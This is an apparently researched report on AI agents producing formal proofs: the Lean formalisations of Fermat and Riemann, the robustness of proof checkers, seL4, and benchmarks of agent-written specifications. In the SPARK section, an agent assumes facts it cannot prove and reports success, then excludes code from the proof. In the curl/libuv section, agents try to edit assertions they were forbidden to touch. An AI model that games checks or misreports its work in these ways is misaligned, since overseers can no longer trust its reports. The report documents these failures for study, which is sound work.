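The mathematics takes one line, and the rest requires knowing Mathlib. The lemma `pow_mul` turns a^(k·m) into (aᵏ)ᵐ, and `pow_pos` is the fact that powers of a positive number are positive. Mathlib's lemma names follow a convention, so experienced users can often guess them. They also know that the order of the factors matters. If the theorem had `m * k` instead of `k * m`, `pow_mul` would produce (aᵐ)ᵏ and the last line would fail.

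Other goals need a specialist. The main proof starts from a supposed solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, where p is prime, and uses it to write down an equation called the Frey curve:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

Wiles showed that curves of this type correspond to modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Kenneth Ribet had proved that the Frey curve's modular form can be exchanged for a simpler one, of a kind that does not exist, so there is no solution. Each step relies on decades of earlier papers, and whoever formalises it has to supply the details those papers leave to the reader.

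Contributors who write definitions also need to judge how general to make them, because later contributors will build on them. Mathlib, for example, states Fermat's claim for any number system with addition and multiplication, so one definition serves for natural numbers, integers and fractions. A definition that covered only natural numbers would have been easier to write, but anyone working with fractions would have had to write another.

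Few people have all these skills, but a good blueprint lets most contributors work without having them all. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on a project in which more than 20 people each proved small steps. Lean checked their work line by line, so Tao could concentrate on the project's overall direction. But this way of working was slow. Thomas Hales's project to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, ran from 2003 to 2014.

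### Why Claude's first attempts stalled

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher with a group at Columbia University, tested how far Claude could get with Fermat's Last Theorem. In the first attempts, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also duplicated one another's work. DAPLab is the Columbia lab that helped build the platform on which the later run succeeded.

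On Prove2Me, every theorem statement is a node in a shared graph, linked to the statements its proof uses. The agents put Fermat's Last Theorem at the top on the first day and worked on the statements beneath it. An agent that has forgotten everything can look at the graph to see what others have proved and what is still missing. The platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so Lean repeats much less work. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for a result before they try to prove it.

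A graph like this is only useful if the statements in it are true, since hours of work can depend on a false one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that agents usually checked whether a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones. Agents also corrected one another's plans. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but on the fourth day another noticed that it depended on Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. In a human project, the blueprint's author judges whether statements are true, how hard they are to prove and what they depend on, so the agents were doing more than filling in steps.

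They greatly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. It has about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. About 7 per cent of those 10.5 million lines came from the failed attempts. Wiles's paper has 129 pages, so at 40 lines a page the Lean version is about 2,500 times as long. This ratio, called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026), is misleading here because Wiles could cite a large literature that Mathlib did not contain.

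People wrote no mathematics or Lean during the run except the one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes commented on priorities. Peng, for example, wrote that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But Claude drew on a lot of earlier human work. The argument came from a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, and Claude adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier project on the same theorem.

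The run used about six billion output tokens from an internal model, so most research groups could not repeat it. They may already be able to formalise smaller results, though. Anthropic researchers took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes, using three personal subscriptions and Prove2Me.

### Buzzard's verdict

Buzzard compiled the code himself and reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that the proof checked out. He noted that its main argument works only for prime exponents of at least 17. The earlier project, by Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and Rodriguez, had already proved the theorem for all regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so no case is missing.

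Buzzard's grant commits him only to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, and Claude proved those results as well. But Buzzard also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and to produce a document in which people can explore the modern proof. Claude formalised the older proof, and Anthropic says its code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Buzzard is still working on the Mathlib additions and the document.

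This is a limitation of the 11-day run, since later projects save work by reusing a library. However, Buzzard said that AI formalisations are now robust enough to build on, and the layers of this one are good evidence that agents can build on their own results. Other people may find it harder, because the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a 96-core machine, and Lean is slow to move between its files.

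Buzzard also thinks the result tells mathematicians "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem, because he was already 99.9 per cent sure that the proof was right. He is excited about what it implies for other papers, some of which rely on results that are "known to the experts" but nobody has written down. If AI can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, it can also identify exactly what those papers assume.

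### Four checks on a proof that nobody has read

Two months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no written version for people to read, which meant that readers had to rely much more on the formal proof. Alpöge wrote in a short note that he had guided Claude to the right setting, and that Claude had then "far outpaced" him. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

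Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* goes through them for the Riemann proof, and they apply equally to Fermat.

| Question | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | Mathlib already had it | Mathlib already had it |
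| Does the code compile? | Buzzard compiled it himself | Dozens of people did, and got the same proof file |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Yes, according to comparator | Yes, according to comparator and con-leche |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | nanoda also accepted it | Lean's kernel, nanoda, con-leche and others accepted it |

Andrew Sutherland of MIT did much of the checking of the Riemann proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that he rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got a proof file of more than 61 billion bytes, identical to the original. The newspaper report on Alpöge's note predicted that the review would take weeks, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

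Most of this needs a large computer and some experience of Lean, and AI agents could run the same commands. The first question is different, because somebody who knows the mathematics has to read the statement. For Fermat, that takes a minute. For the Riemann Hypothesis, Mathlib's statement comes down to one line:

```lean
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
  s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
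```

In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because zeta is undefined at 1, but a Lean function has to return a value for every input.

The real difficulty is in `riemannZeta`. Textbooks often introduce zeta as the sum

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which only makes sense when the real part of s is greater than 1. Zeta is never 0 in that region, so a formal statement that covered only that region would be true for a trivial reason. The hypothesis is about an extension of the sum to the other complex numbers, and somebody had to define this extension in Lean. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they did so. They also used their definitions to prove a classical theorem by Dirichlet about prime numbers. A wrong definition would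 probably have made that proof fail, so it is good evidence that they got the definitions right. It also came before Claude had any reason to prefer a convenient definition.

Inspecting the axioms is easier when there are only the usual ones. Both proofs depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An extension of the Riemann proof to further functions needs more care. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the organisation Axiom Math openly based it on three extra axioms, which stand for theorems from the literature. An independent check confirmed that there were no others. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the theorem it represents, because a small mistake could make the axiom false, and any statement could then be proved.

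### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The statement itself can be the subject of a dispute even when everyone accepts the proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, and ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force on it. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth.

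The Hindustan Times report describes OpenAI's result as a solution to a forced version of the problem. To prove that a forced flow can break down, one may choose a smooth force f as well as the starting flow, which is the only choice in the unforced version. An unforced example of breakdown would settle both questions, because f = 0 is allowed, but a forced example leaves the unforced question open.

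The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and the official description, by Charles Fefferman, allows a smooth force in an example of breakdown. A forced result could therefore solve the problem as written without answering the question that many mathematicians had in mind. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports a continuing debate over whether OpenAI's proof answers the original question. Proof checkers cannot settle what that question was. In the same article, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that the proof has hundreds of thousands of lines and passed checkers that community members had built themselves.

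The formal theorem would have been useless if it had not required the force f to be smooth. The first equation sets f equal to a combination of u, p and their derivatives, so if u and p are smooth, f must be too. Any force that is not smooth therefore rules out a smooth solution, and Lean would accept this one-line argument as a proof of breakdown. A reviewer who knows Lean but not fluid dynamics could easily fail to notice that the condition was missing.

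Safety specifications are more like the Navier–Stokes problem than Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what Fermat's claim means, whereas a safety requirement for a new system is usually as new as the system. A program may also change after someone has proved it correct.

### From a checked proof to an understood one

On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a Navier–Stokes result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as stronger than OpenAI's. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, dated 4 December 2026, welcomed the Riemann announcement and said that the institute was following the work to understand both results. The institute has not yet accepted either as a prize-winning solution. Its rules require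 broad acceptance based on understanding as well as correctness.

Understanding of the Riemann proof is growing quickly. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read and one of about 76,000. The original had 17 million lines, so most of them were unnecessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that both versions passed independent checks, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a partial written account of the ideas. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes six pages on the core of the argument, which Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published on 2 December. Other written versions, produced with help from AI, run to more than a thousand pages, and no one has yet reviewed them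 in full.

A formal proof makes this kind of work much safer. Sernau's team could remove more than 99 per cent of the code and use Lean to confirm that the rest still proved the theorem. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page proof of the same hypothesis without AI, but there is no such automatic check for it. Mathematicians were still reading his draft after the checkers had accepted Alpöge's code.

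### Who can maintain the checkers

A bug in Lean would have made little difference to anyone's confidence in Fermat's Last Theorem, because experts had understood the proof for 30 years. But when no person understands a proof, the checkers are almost the only reason to believe it. The two bugs that came to light in July 2026 had led Lean's kernel to accept false theorems only weeks before the Fermat run.

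According to Lean's release note of 22 July, the first bug did not affect proofs checked with comparator. The second bug did affect them until the developers fixed it, within an hour of the formal report. The checker nanoda had also just needed a fix, so Lean's release note of 28 July advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both programs. The organisation that develops Lean promised to pay for more testing and more independent checkers. In September Trail of Bits published another fault, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

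Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* repeats the usual case for independent kernels. A second checker is good protection against accidental bugs, but weaker protection against someone who looks for a bug in each. An AI prover that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof could also find a bug without being asked to look for one.

The Riemann proof had a stronger safeguard. According to the joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. These proofs assume that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound, and users must still trust the compiler and the hardware. All the checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contained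 only data, so no program hidden in the 17 million lines could interfere with them.

Very few people can build or repair such tools. Writing a kernel requires knowing type theory that most Lean users can ignore and thinking like an attacker. It also requires great care, because one wrong case can make every theorem provable. Proving a kernel correct further requires showing that each of its rules holds when types are interpreted as sets. Mathlib contributors rarely practise any of these skills. The people who do include Lean's developers, Carneiro (who wrote Lean4Lean), and the outside programmers whose checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

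AI is starting to contribute to this work too, and it helped expose both July bugs. Its bug findings are easier to trust than its fixes, because a proof of a false theorem shows beyond doubt that something is wrong. A fix needs someone who can judge whether the new rule is right in every case.

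## The skills of verifying software, from seL4 to agent-written code

A proof checker is a program, so proving one correct is software verification. The same methods apply to compilers, cryptographic code and operating systems. Until recently, specialists wrote nearly all the proofs by hand. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that a team in Australia reported verifying in 2009.

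### Three descriptions of one kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can affect every other program. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, says 7,500 lines of the C are verified, with 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof, or about 27 lines of proof for each verified line. It estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. A later breakdown in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives two person-years for design and programming, 11 for the proof and nine for the tools.

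The engineers described the kernel at three levels of detail. The scheduler, which decides which thread of a program runs next, shows how the levels differ.

| Layer | How it chooses the next thread |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any runnable thread, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | The first runnable thread in a search that starts with the highest priority |
| C code | The same search, carried out with pointers and linked lists |

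Operating-system developers first wrote the middle layer as a prototype in the programming language Haskell. They could run it on simulated hardware, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The team then rewrote the kernel by hand in C to make it fast.

The main theorem is that each layer refines the one above it, meaning the lower layer can only do what the higher layer allows. To prove this, the engineers define when a state of one layer matches a state of the other. In a simplified scheduler, the abstract state might contain the set {A, B} of runnable threads, and the C code's memory matches it if the linked lists contain exactly A and B. They then prove that, from any pair of matching states, for every step the C code can take, the specification has a step that leads to matching states again. If the code picks A, the specification could have picked A too. If the code could pick a blocked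 thread, the specification would have no matching step and the proof would fail.

Refinement lets engineers prove many security properties about the abstract specification and then apply them to the C code. But it guarantees only what that specification requires. The abstract specification allows the kernel to run the idle thread at any time, so a scheduler that never ran any program would also refine it. The executable specification fixes the priorities, so anyone who needs urgent threads to run first has to rely on it.

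About 80 per cent of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved concern invariants. A typical invariant is that whenever a list's forward link leads from A to B, the backward link leads from B to A. The engineers had to prove that the entire kernel preserves this invariant, because even a function that doesn't edit the list could damage it by writing to the wrong address. Adding an element also breaks the invariant when one link has changed but the other hasn't, so unrelated code must not run between the two changes.

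Changing the code takes a lot of work for the same reason. A new function must preserve every existing invariant, and a new data structure adds invariants that every existing function must preserve. The team did more of this work when it added a faster route for messages between programs and proved it correct. It also proved that the kernel enforces access rights and can keep programs isolated from one another. By 2017 the proof was about 480,000 lines long, according to Fisher and colleagues.

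The engineers also designed the kernel to be easier to verify. They left interrupts off most of the time and checked for them at a few chosen points, so that other code could not run halfway through an operation. They restricted the proof to a single processor and banned some features of C, such as taking the address of a local variable. They still had to assume that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. A later proof that the compiled program matches the C code made it unnecessary to assume the compiler was correct.

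### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested seL4 and other verified software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. A red team of professional attackers received the source code and documentation for several vehicles and had six weeks to break into them. At the start of the programme, the team could take over a quadcopter in flight and lock out its operator.

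Researchers then replaced the quadcopter's software, writing much of it in new languages that rule out memory errors. They proved that the new software drops any message without valid credentials. After another six weeks, the attackers had not found a way in.

For the next, harder test, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the verified code that handled communication with the ground and one for Linux and an unverified camera application. The attackers got administrator access to the Linux partition, so they could run any code there. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not get out of the partition or affect the flight. They had no more success against a Boeing helicopter with a similar design.

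A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, and the rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware. But the test also covered things outside the theorems, such as whether the engineers had configured seL4 correctly. It showed that a team can verify the part that confines everything else and leave the rest unverified. The same arrangement could confine an AI agent that nobody knows how to verify, at least where the danger is what the agent can do to other software on the machine.

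### Separation logic with two pointers

Separation logic is a way to avoid re-examining the whole of memory whenever a program writes to one address. Take two lines of C:

```c
*p = 5;
*q = 7;
```

The first line stores 5 at address p, and the second stores 7 at address q. Afterwards p still holds 5 only if p and q are different addresses. In ordinary logic, the proof has to assume p ≠ q, and a program with ten pointers could need 45 such assumptions, one for each pair. Separation logic describes the memory between the two lines as

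p ↦ 5 ∗ q ↦ 2,

where 2 is whatever q held before. The star means that the two facts are about separate pieces of memory. The second line needs only the piece at q, which it changes from q ↦ 2 to q ↦ 7. A general rule then says that everything on the other side of the star stays as it was, so the memory ends up as p ↦ 5 ∗ q ↦ 7. The proof for the second line never mentions p, and it would be just as short if the program had a thousand other pointers.

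The same idea helps with concurrency. If two threads own separate pieces of memory, neither can disturb the other, so engineers can reason about each thread on its own. This is harder when threads share memory and have to take turns. Rocq's Iris framework handles these cases, and its proofs are reputed to be among the most difficult in software verification.

### What mathematical experience leaves out

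People who formalise mathematics take most of their definitions from earlier work. For example, Mathlib already had the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. In software verification, by contrast, nobody had a ready-made definition of a correct kernel.

Fisher and colleagues use this difference to explain why seL4 took 13 person-years to write and prove, not counting the tools, while the CompCert compiler took three. A compiler is correct if the compiled program behaves only in ways the source program allows. That can be stated in one sentence, whereas a kernel's specification has to describe every operation the kernel offers. CompCert's developers could also verify its more than ten passes one at a time, but the parts of a kernel depend on one another too much to be verified separately.

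*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much proofs about software rely on definitions from their own project. It contains 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, including compilers, programming languages and cryptographic circuits. An average theorem depends, directly or indirectly, on about 38 definitions and lemmas from its own project and 11 from libraries. Problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark of competition mathematics, depend on about three library items and nothing else.

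One specialised model's skill at Mathlib-style proofs carried over badly to these tasks. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, solved 5.6 per cent of them when given exactly the project definitions and lemmas it needed, while the general models Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 41.0 and 31.2 per cent under the same conditions. When the models instead received the whole project, or as much of it as would fit, Goedel-Prover-V2's score fell to 5.2 per cent, Gemini's to 34.8 and Claude's to 23.2.

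This is weaker evidence about transfer than it first appears, because Goedel-Prover-V2 has only 32 billion parameters and did not get the three rounds of error messages that the general models used to repair their proofs. Xin and colleagues leave open why it did so badly. Aristotle, another specialised prover, solved 69 per cent of an easier set of 100 tasks, slightly more than Gemini's 65 per cent.

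Those 100 tasks were easier because the provers could also see earlier lemmas in the same file. Without those lemmas, Gemini's score fell from 65 to 41 per cent. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out which intermediate facts to prove, and the projects' human authors had already done that.

The proofs also differ from those for small, self-contained programs. About 71 per cent of Gemini's successful proofs used induction or split the problem into cases, compared with 38 per cent on Verina, a benchmark of such programs. A single automatic tactic never completed a proof, partly because Xin and colleagues had left out theorems that standard automation could prove. Someone who has worked through *Logical Foundations* would recognise this style of proof more readily than someone who has only used Mathlib to prove inequalities.

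Software proofs also have to keep working when the program changes. For example, a Rocq proof may have to establish a dozen conditions, most of them trivial. An engineer can finish the trivial ones with a separate `done` command for each, or clear them all at once with `try done`. Rocq accepts both proofs, but if a colleague adds a condition near the top of the list, every later `done` in the first proof may be applied to the wrong condition, while the second proof will probably need one new step. Experienced engineers write the second kind by habit, while AI systems often start with the first.

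### All 4,257 lemmas of Iris

By the summer of 2026, general coding agents could write proofs that had previously needed Iris specialists. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, removed the human proofs from Iris's four core modules and asked Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, to write new ones. Earlier AI provers for Rocq followed human-designed strategies, such as predicting one tactic at a time, and proved 12 to 48 per cent of their test theorems. In this study, the agent received a whole lemma and could choose its own approach.

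A program around the agent blocked edits that left a proof unfinished, assumed the goal as an axiom or imported new modules. After each attempt it ran Rocq, checked that the agent had not removed or altered the lemma, and stopped any step that took longer than five minutes. If the attempt failed, the agent received the error and the remaining goal and could try again, up to 30 times. The agent had no access to the internet or to the project's history, where it could have found the original proofs.

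The agent proved every lemma in the main test and in three others.

| Source of the lemmas | Lemmas proved | Proved at the first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core modules (Rocq) | 4,257 of 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| RustBelt's proofs about Rust's standard libraries (Rocq) | 217 of 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang, a library about regular languages (Rocq) | 318 of 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
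| Three files missing from the Lean version of Iris | 72 of 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

The Iris core took about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma, on a flat-rate subscription. The only human work during the run was starting it.

Iris is public, so Claude may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues say Claude's proofs differ from the originals except where a lemma has an obvious one-line proof. The 72 Lean lemmas are better evidence that Claude wasn't recalling proofs, since nobody had proved them in Lean, though proofs of the same theory existed in Rocq. In a smaller comparison, the open model Kimi K2.6 also proved all 40 lemmas, but took about seven times as long. It often failed on lemmas whose proofs needed more than about 50 lines.

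A bigger limitation is that the agent started from a finished design. Iris's developers had already chosen its definitions and arranged thousands of lemmas in an order that works. The agent often looked for a similar lemma nearby and adapted its proof. It also did better when the steps were smaller. The Lean version splits the same material into 72 lemmas instead of Rocq's 49, and the agent proved 90.3 per cent of the Lean lemmas at the first attempt, compared with 75.5 per cent of the Rocq ones.

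These results are far better than those on VeriSoftBench, but the two are hard to compare. VeriSoftBench tested older models, gave them fewer chances to correct a proof and did not let them explore the project's files for themselves.

### Security software with a mistake in the key

Agents can also write the program, its specification and its proofs together. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes supervising agents that produced most of a 77,700-line collection of security software, including encryption, secure connections and a messaging client. He switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to reduce costs, and noticed no difference in quality.

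The agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. The tool GNATprove reads a SPARK program and lists everything that must be true for it to run safely and meet its contracts. If the program reads item i of a 32-item array, for example, GNATprove must show that i is always between the first and last positions. It passes these proof obligations to SMT solvers. All 49,280 obligations in the collection have proofs. The solvers could not prove two facts about encryption code, so an agent proved those in Isabelle.

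For the simplest algorithms, such as the hash functions and the encryption standard AES, GNATprove showed that the code computes the right result. But the 49,280 obligations establish much less than a reader would expect from their number, because for the newer "post-quantum" algorithms and all the network protocols, GNATprove mainly showed that the code runs without errors such as overflows or reads outside an array.

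Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in model fees. One of them, the post-quantum key-exchange method FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks for a similar program and proof. The ratio is about 40 to 1, or 20 to 1 including review and the work of preparing the agents' instructions. Philipp presents this single comparison only as an illustration.

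Several faults got past GNATprove.

| Fault | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| FrodoKEM's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version | Official test vectors for the larger versions |
| The code for SSH, a protocol for secure logins, mixed two ingredients of its keys in the wrong order | A connection to OpenSSH, an independent program |
| An agent told GNATprove to assume facts that it could not prove, then reported success | Human review |

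The SSH fault shows why the proofs could not help. The standard defines each key as

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id),

where ‖ joins pieces of data, K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange and X is a letter that says which key this is. The agent swapped H and X. The result still had the right length and caused no overflow, so every obligation passed. The opening exchange worked too, because it doesn't use these keys. The first encrypted packet then came out as nonsense. If both computers had run the agent's code, they would have derived the same wrong keys and understood each other perfectly.

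A contract stating the formula would have ruled out this fault, but only if its author had read the standard correctly. An agent that misreads the standard could put the same mistake in the code, the contract and the tests. The official test vectors and OpenSSH were useful because other people had made them.

After the third fault, Philipp told the agents not to hide weak code behind assumptions. They then began to exclude sections of code from the proof. He couldn't ban this automatically because some code, such as the networking code, has to stay outside the proof.

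The proofs also leave out the unverified compiler that SPARK programs go through. In 2026 the proofs of a verified compression program turned out not to cover a bug in the language's runtime, the support code shared by every program in that language. In 2011 John Regehr reported that random test programs had exposed 325 bugs in C compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

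### Three old bugs in curl and libuv

Most existing software has no specification, and rewriting it in SPARK or Rocq would take too long. But developers often write assertions, which are conditions that should always hold at a given point in a program. A tool like CBMC, a model checker for C, can check whether any input violates an assertion. It can't analyze a whole project like curl, a widely used data-transfer tool with more than 630,000 lines of code. An engineer first has to build a proof harness, a small artificial environment for a single function.

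Suppose the function calls a helper that returns a number from 0 to 100, but overflows and returns −100 on one extreme input. The harness replaces the helper with a short description of what it can return. CBMC may miss a real bug if the description leaves out −100, or report failures that could never happen if it allows every number. Writing a description that avoids both problems requires knowledge of the whole project.

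Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026), in *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, gave this job to an agent based on the model gpt-6-luna. They chose two bugs from curl's history and one from libuv, a C library, and told the agent which function to examine. CBMC detected all three bugs using the harnesses the agent built. A separate step checked whether each failure could really occur and stopped 11 false reports.

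Proving the corrected versions safe was harder. CBMC succeeded for libuv but reached no verdict on either corrected version of curl. Two of the three original harnesses still worked after the bug fix, but the third needed changes, so this kind of proof also needs maintenance.

In libuv, the assertion was wrong. It rejected the highest valid Unicode character, which the code handled properly, so the developers corrected the assertion. A model checker can only report that the code and the assertion disagree, so someone has to know which is right. The agents were not reliable judges of this, because they sometimes tried to change the developers' assertions even though the researchers had forbidden this.

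### Theorems that say too little

Agents do much worse when they have to decide what to prove. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* contains 884 small Python programs. For each one, an agent must write a Lean version with tests, a specification and theorems. The researchers compare the theorems with those in a human-reviewed reference file.

Every file that OpenAI's Codex wrote with GPT-5.4 compiled, but the theorems covered only about 10 per cent of the content of the reference theorems. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same result. The highest coverage of any system was 15.6 per cent. Many files contained theorems with `sorry` in place of a proof, and others had complete proofs that established nothing useful about the program.

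One task is a function that copies data only if the destination has enough room, and otherwise refuses. The reference file includes this theorem, where `none` means that the function refused:

```lean
theorem no_overflow (dst src : List Nat) :
    safeCopy dst src ≠ none → src.length ≤ dst.length
```

An agent that only proves what the function returns for a few examples would miss this condition, even though the function exists to guarantee it. The theorem alone is not enough, since a function that refuses every request satisfies it. A good specification also needs a theorem that the function makes a correct copy whenever there is room.

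The coverage figure of 10 per cent is approximate, but only a very large scoring error could turn it into a good result. A language model did the scoring, and the researchers found a correlation of about 0.61 between a similar automatic check and human ratings. An agent can also lose marks for a sensible specification that differs from the reference. Some theorems in the reference files still have incomplete proofs that rely on `sorry`.

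### Whether the job has moved to specifications

Many people in the field now say that engineers will stop writing proofs and will design and judge specifications instead. The evidence is strongest for the first half of this claim. In a direct test using Iris, Kan and colleagues found that an agent could supply thousands of expert-level proofs once people had stated the lemmas. A similar agent might have saved much of the 11 person-years that seL4's engineers spent on proof, but some of that time presumably went into discovering the invariants, a task the experiment did not test.

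The second half assumes that people are still better than AI at specifications. VeriBench supports this, with the reservations above. Philipp's agents did write their own specifications, which he only reviewed, but they had detailed published standards to follow and could use official tests to correct their mistakes. VeriBench's agents had to infer a program's purpose from its code. A requirement for a new AI system would probably have no published standard or official tests.

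There is less evidence that reviewing specifications can replace reviewing code. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, proposes that engineers read only the specification, perhaps 25 lines, and never the code or the proof. He estimates that this would reduce human review effort by more than 90 per cent, but he had not yet measured it. He had also designed an experiment to test how readable specifications are, but no readers had taken part. He did measure the cost of having an agent specify and verify its own code. On five Rust components, verified code cost up to 2.9 times as much as code without proofs, and less than 1.4 times as much for three of them.

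The roundtable views that Roychoudhury and colleagues summarised are informed opinions of the same kind, as is Ammann's expectation that human attention will shift to specifications. None of these sources measures whether engineers who review specifications miss more faults than engineers who review code.

The relevant results are discouraging. In the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues, people often misjudged specifications. In the SPARK project, an expert reviewed the specifications, but tests, not this review, exposed the faults in FrodoKEM and SSH. Human review was worth doing because it caught the agent's false assumptions, but it would not have been enough alone.

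Hickey would automatically check for contradictory assumptions and run mutation tests on the program before a person sees the specification. These checks could catch a specification that is too weak, such as a theorem about copying that a function can satisfy by refusing everything. They are unlikely to catch one that is precise but wrong, such as a key formula with two inputs swapped. To catch that kind of error, the engineer needs to know the subject well enough to find a test that does not depend on the agent's reading of the standard.

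## The expertise recruited by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Most of the projects described so far began with people who already had the necessary skills, but the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, had to decide which skills to pay for. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA has published its plans, its calls for proposals and the names of many of the people it funds, so the programme is good evidence of whom a large provable-safety effort recruits. The needs changed quickly, and in November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine learning part of the programme before awarding the main grant.

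### A gatekeeper for other AI systems

David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme. His 2024 plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that allows another AI system to act only within agreed limits. If an AI agent decided when thousands of batteries on a power grid should charge, the gatekeeper would need a world model of the grid and a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout.

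General AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, then search for a proof that the agent meets the specification. Developers would also retrain one of these models to become the agent, in a form that is easier to verify. A backup controller with stronger guarantees would take over whenever verification failed.

The plan had three areas. The first, called scaffolding, covers the first four rows of this table.

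| Part of the plan | Intended result | Expertise sought |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | A precise language for models, specifications and certificates | Category theory, probability, logic, type theory |
| Infrastructure | A shared database that stores and checks them | Databases, version control, proof checking |
| Interaction | Tools with which people write and audit them | Interface design |
| Sociotechnical work | Ways for affected groups to agree on acceptable risks | Economics, law, social science, philosophy |
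| Machine learning | AI systems that write models, find proofs and train controllers | Machine learning research and engineering, information security |
| Applications | A working system in at least one industry | Industry specialists and product developers |

Dalrymple aimed each area at a common objection. Scaffolding would address the claim that nobody can specify safety in the real world. Machine learning would address the claim that provably safe systems will perform too badly to compete, and applications would address the claim that companies will ignore such systems.

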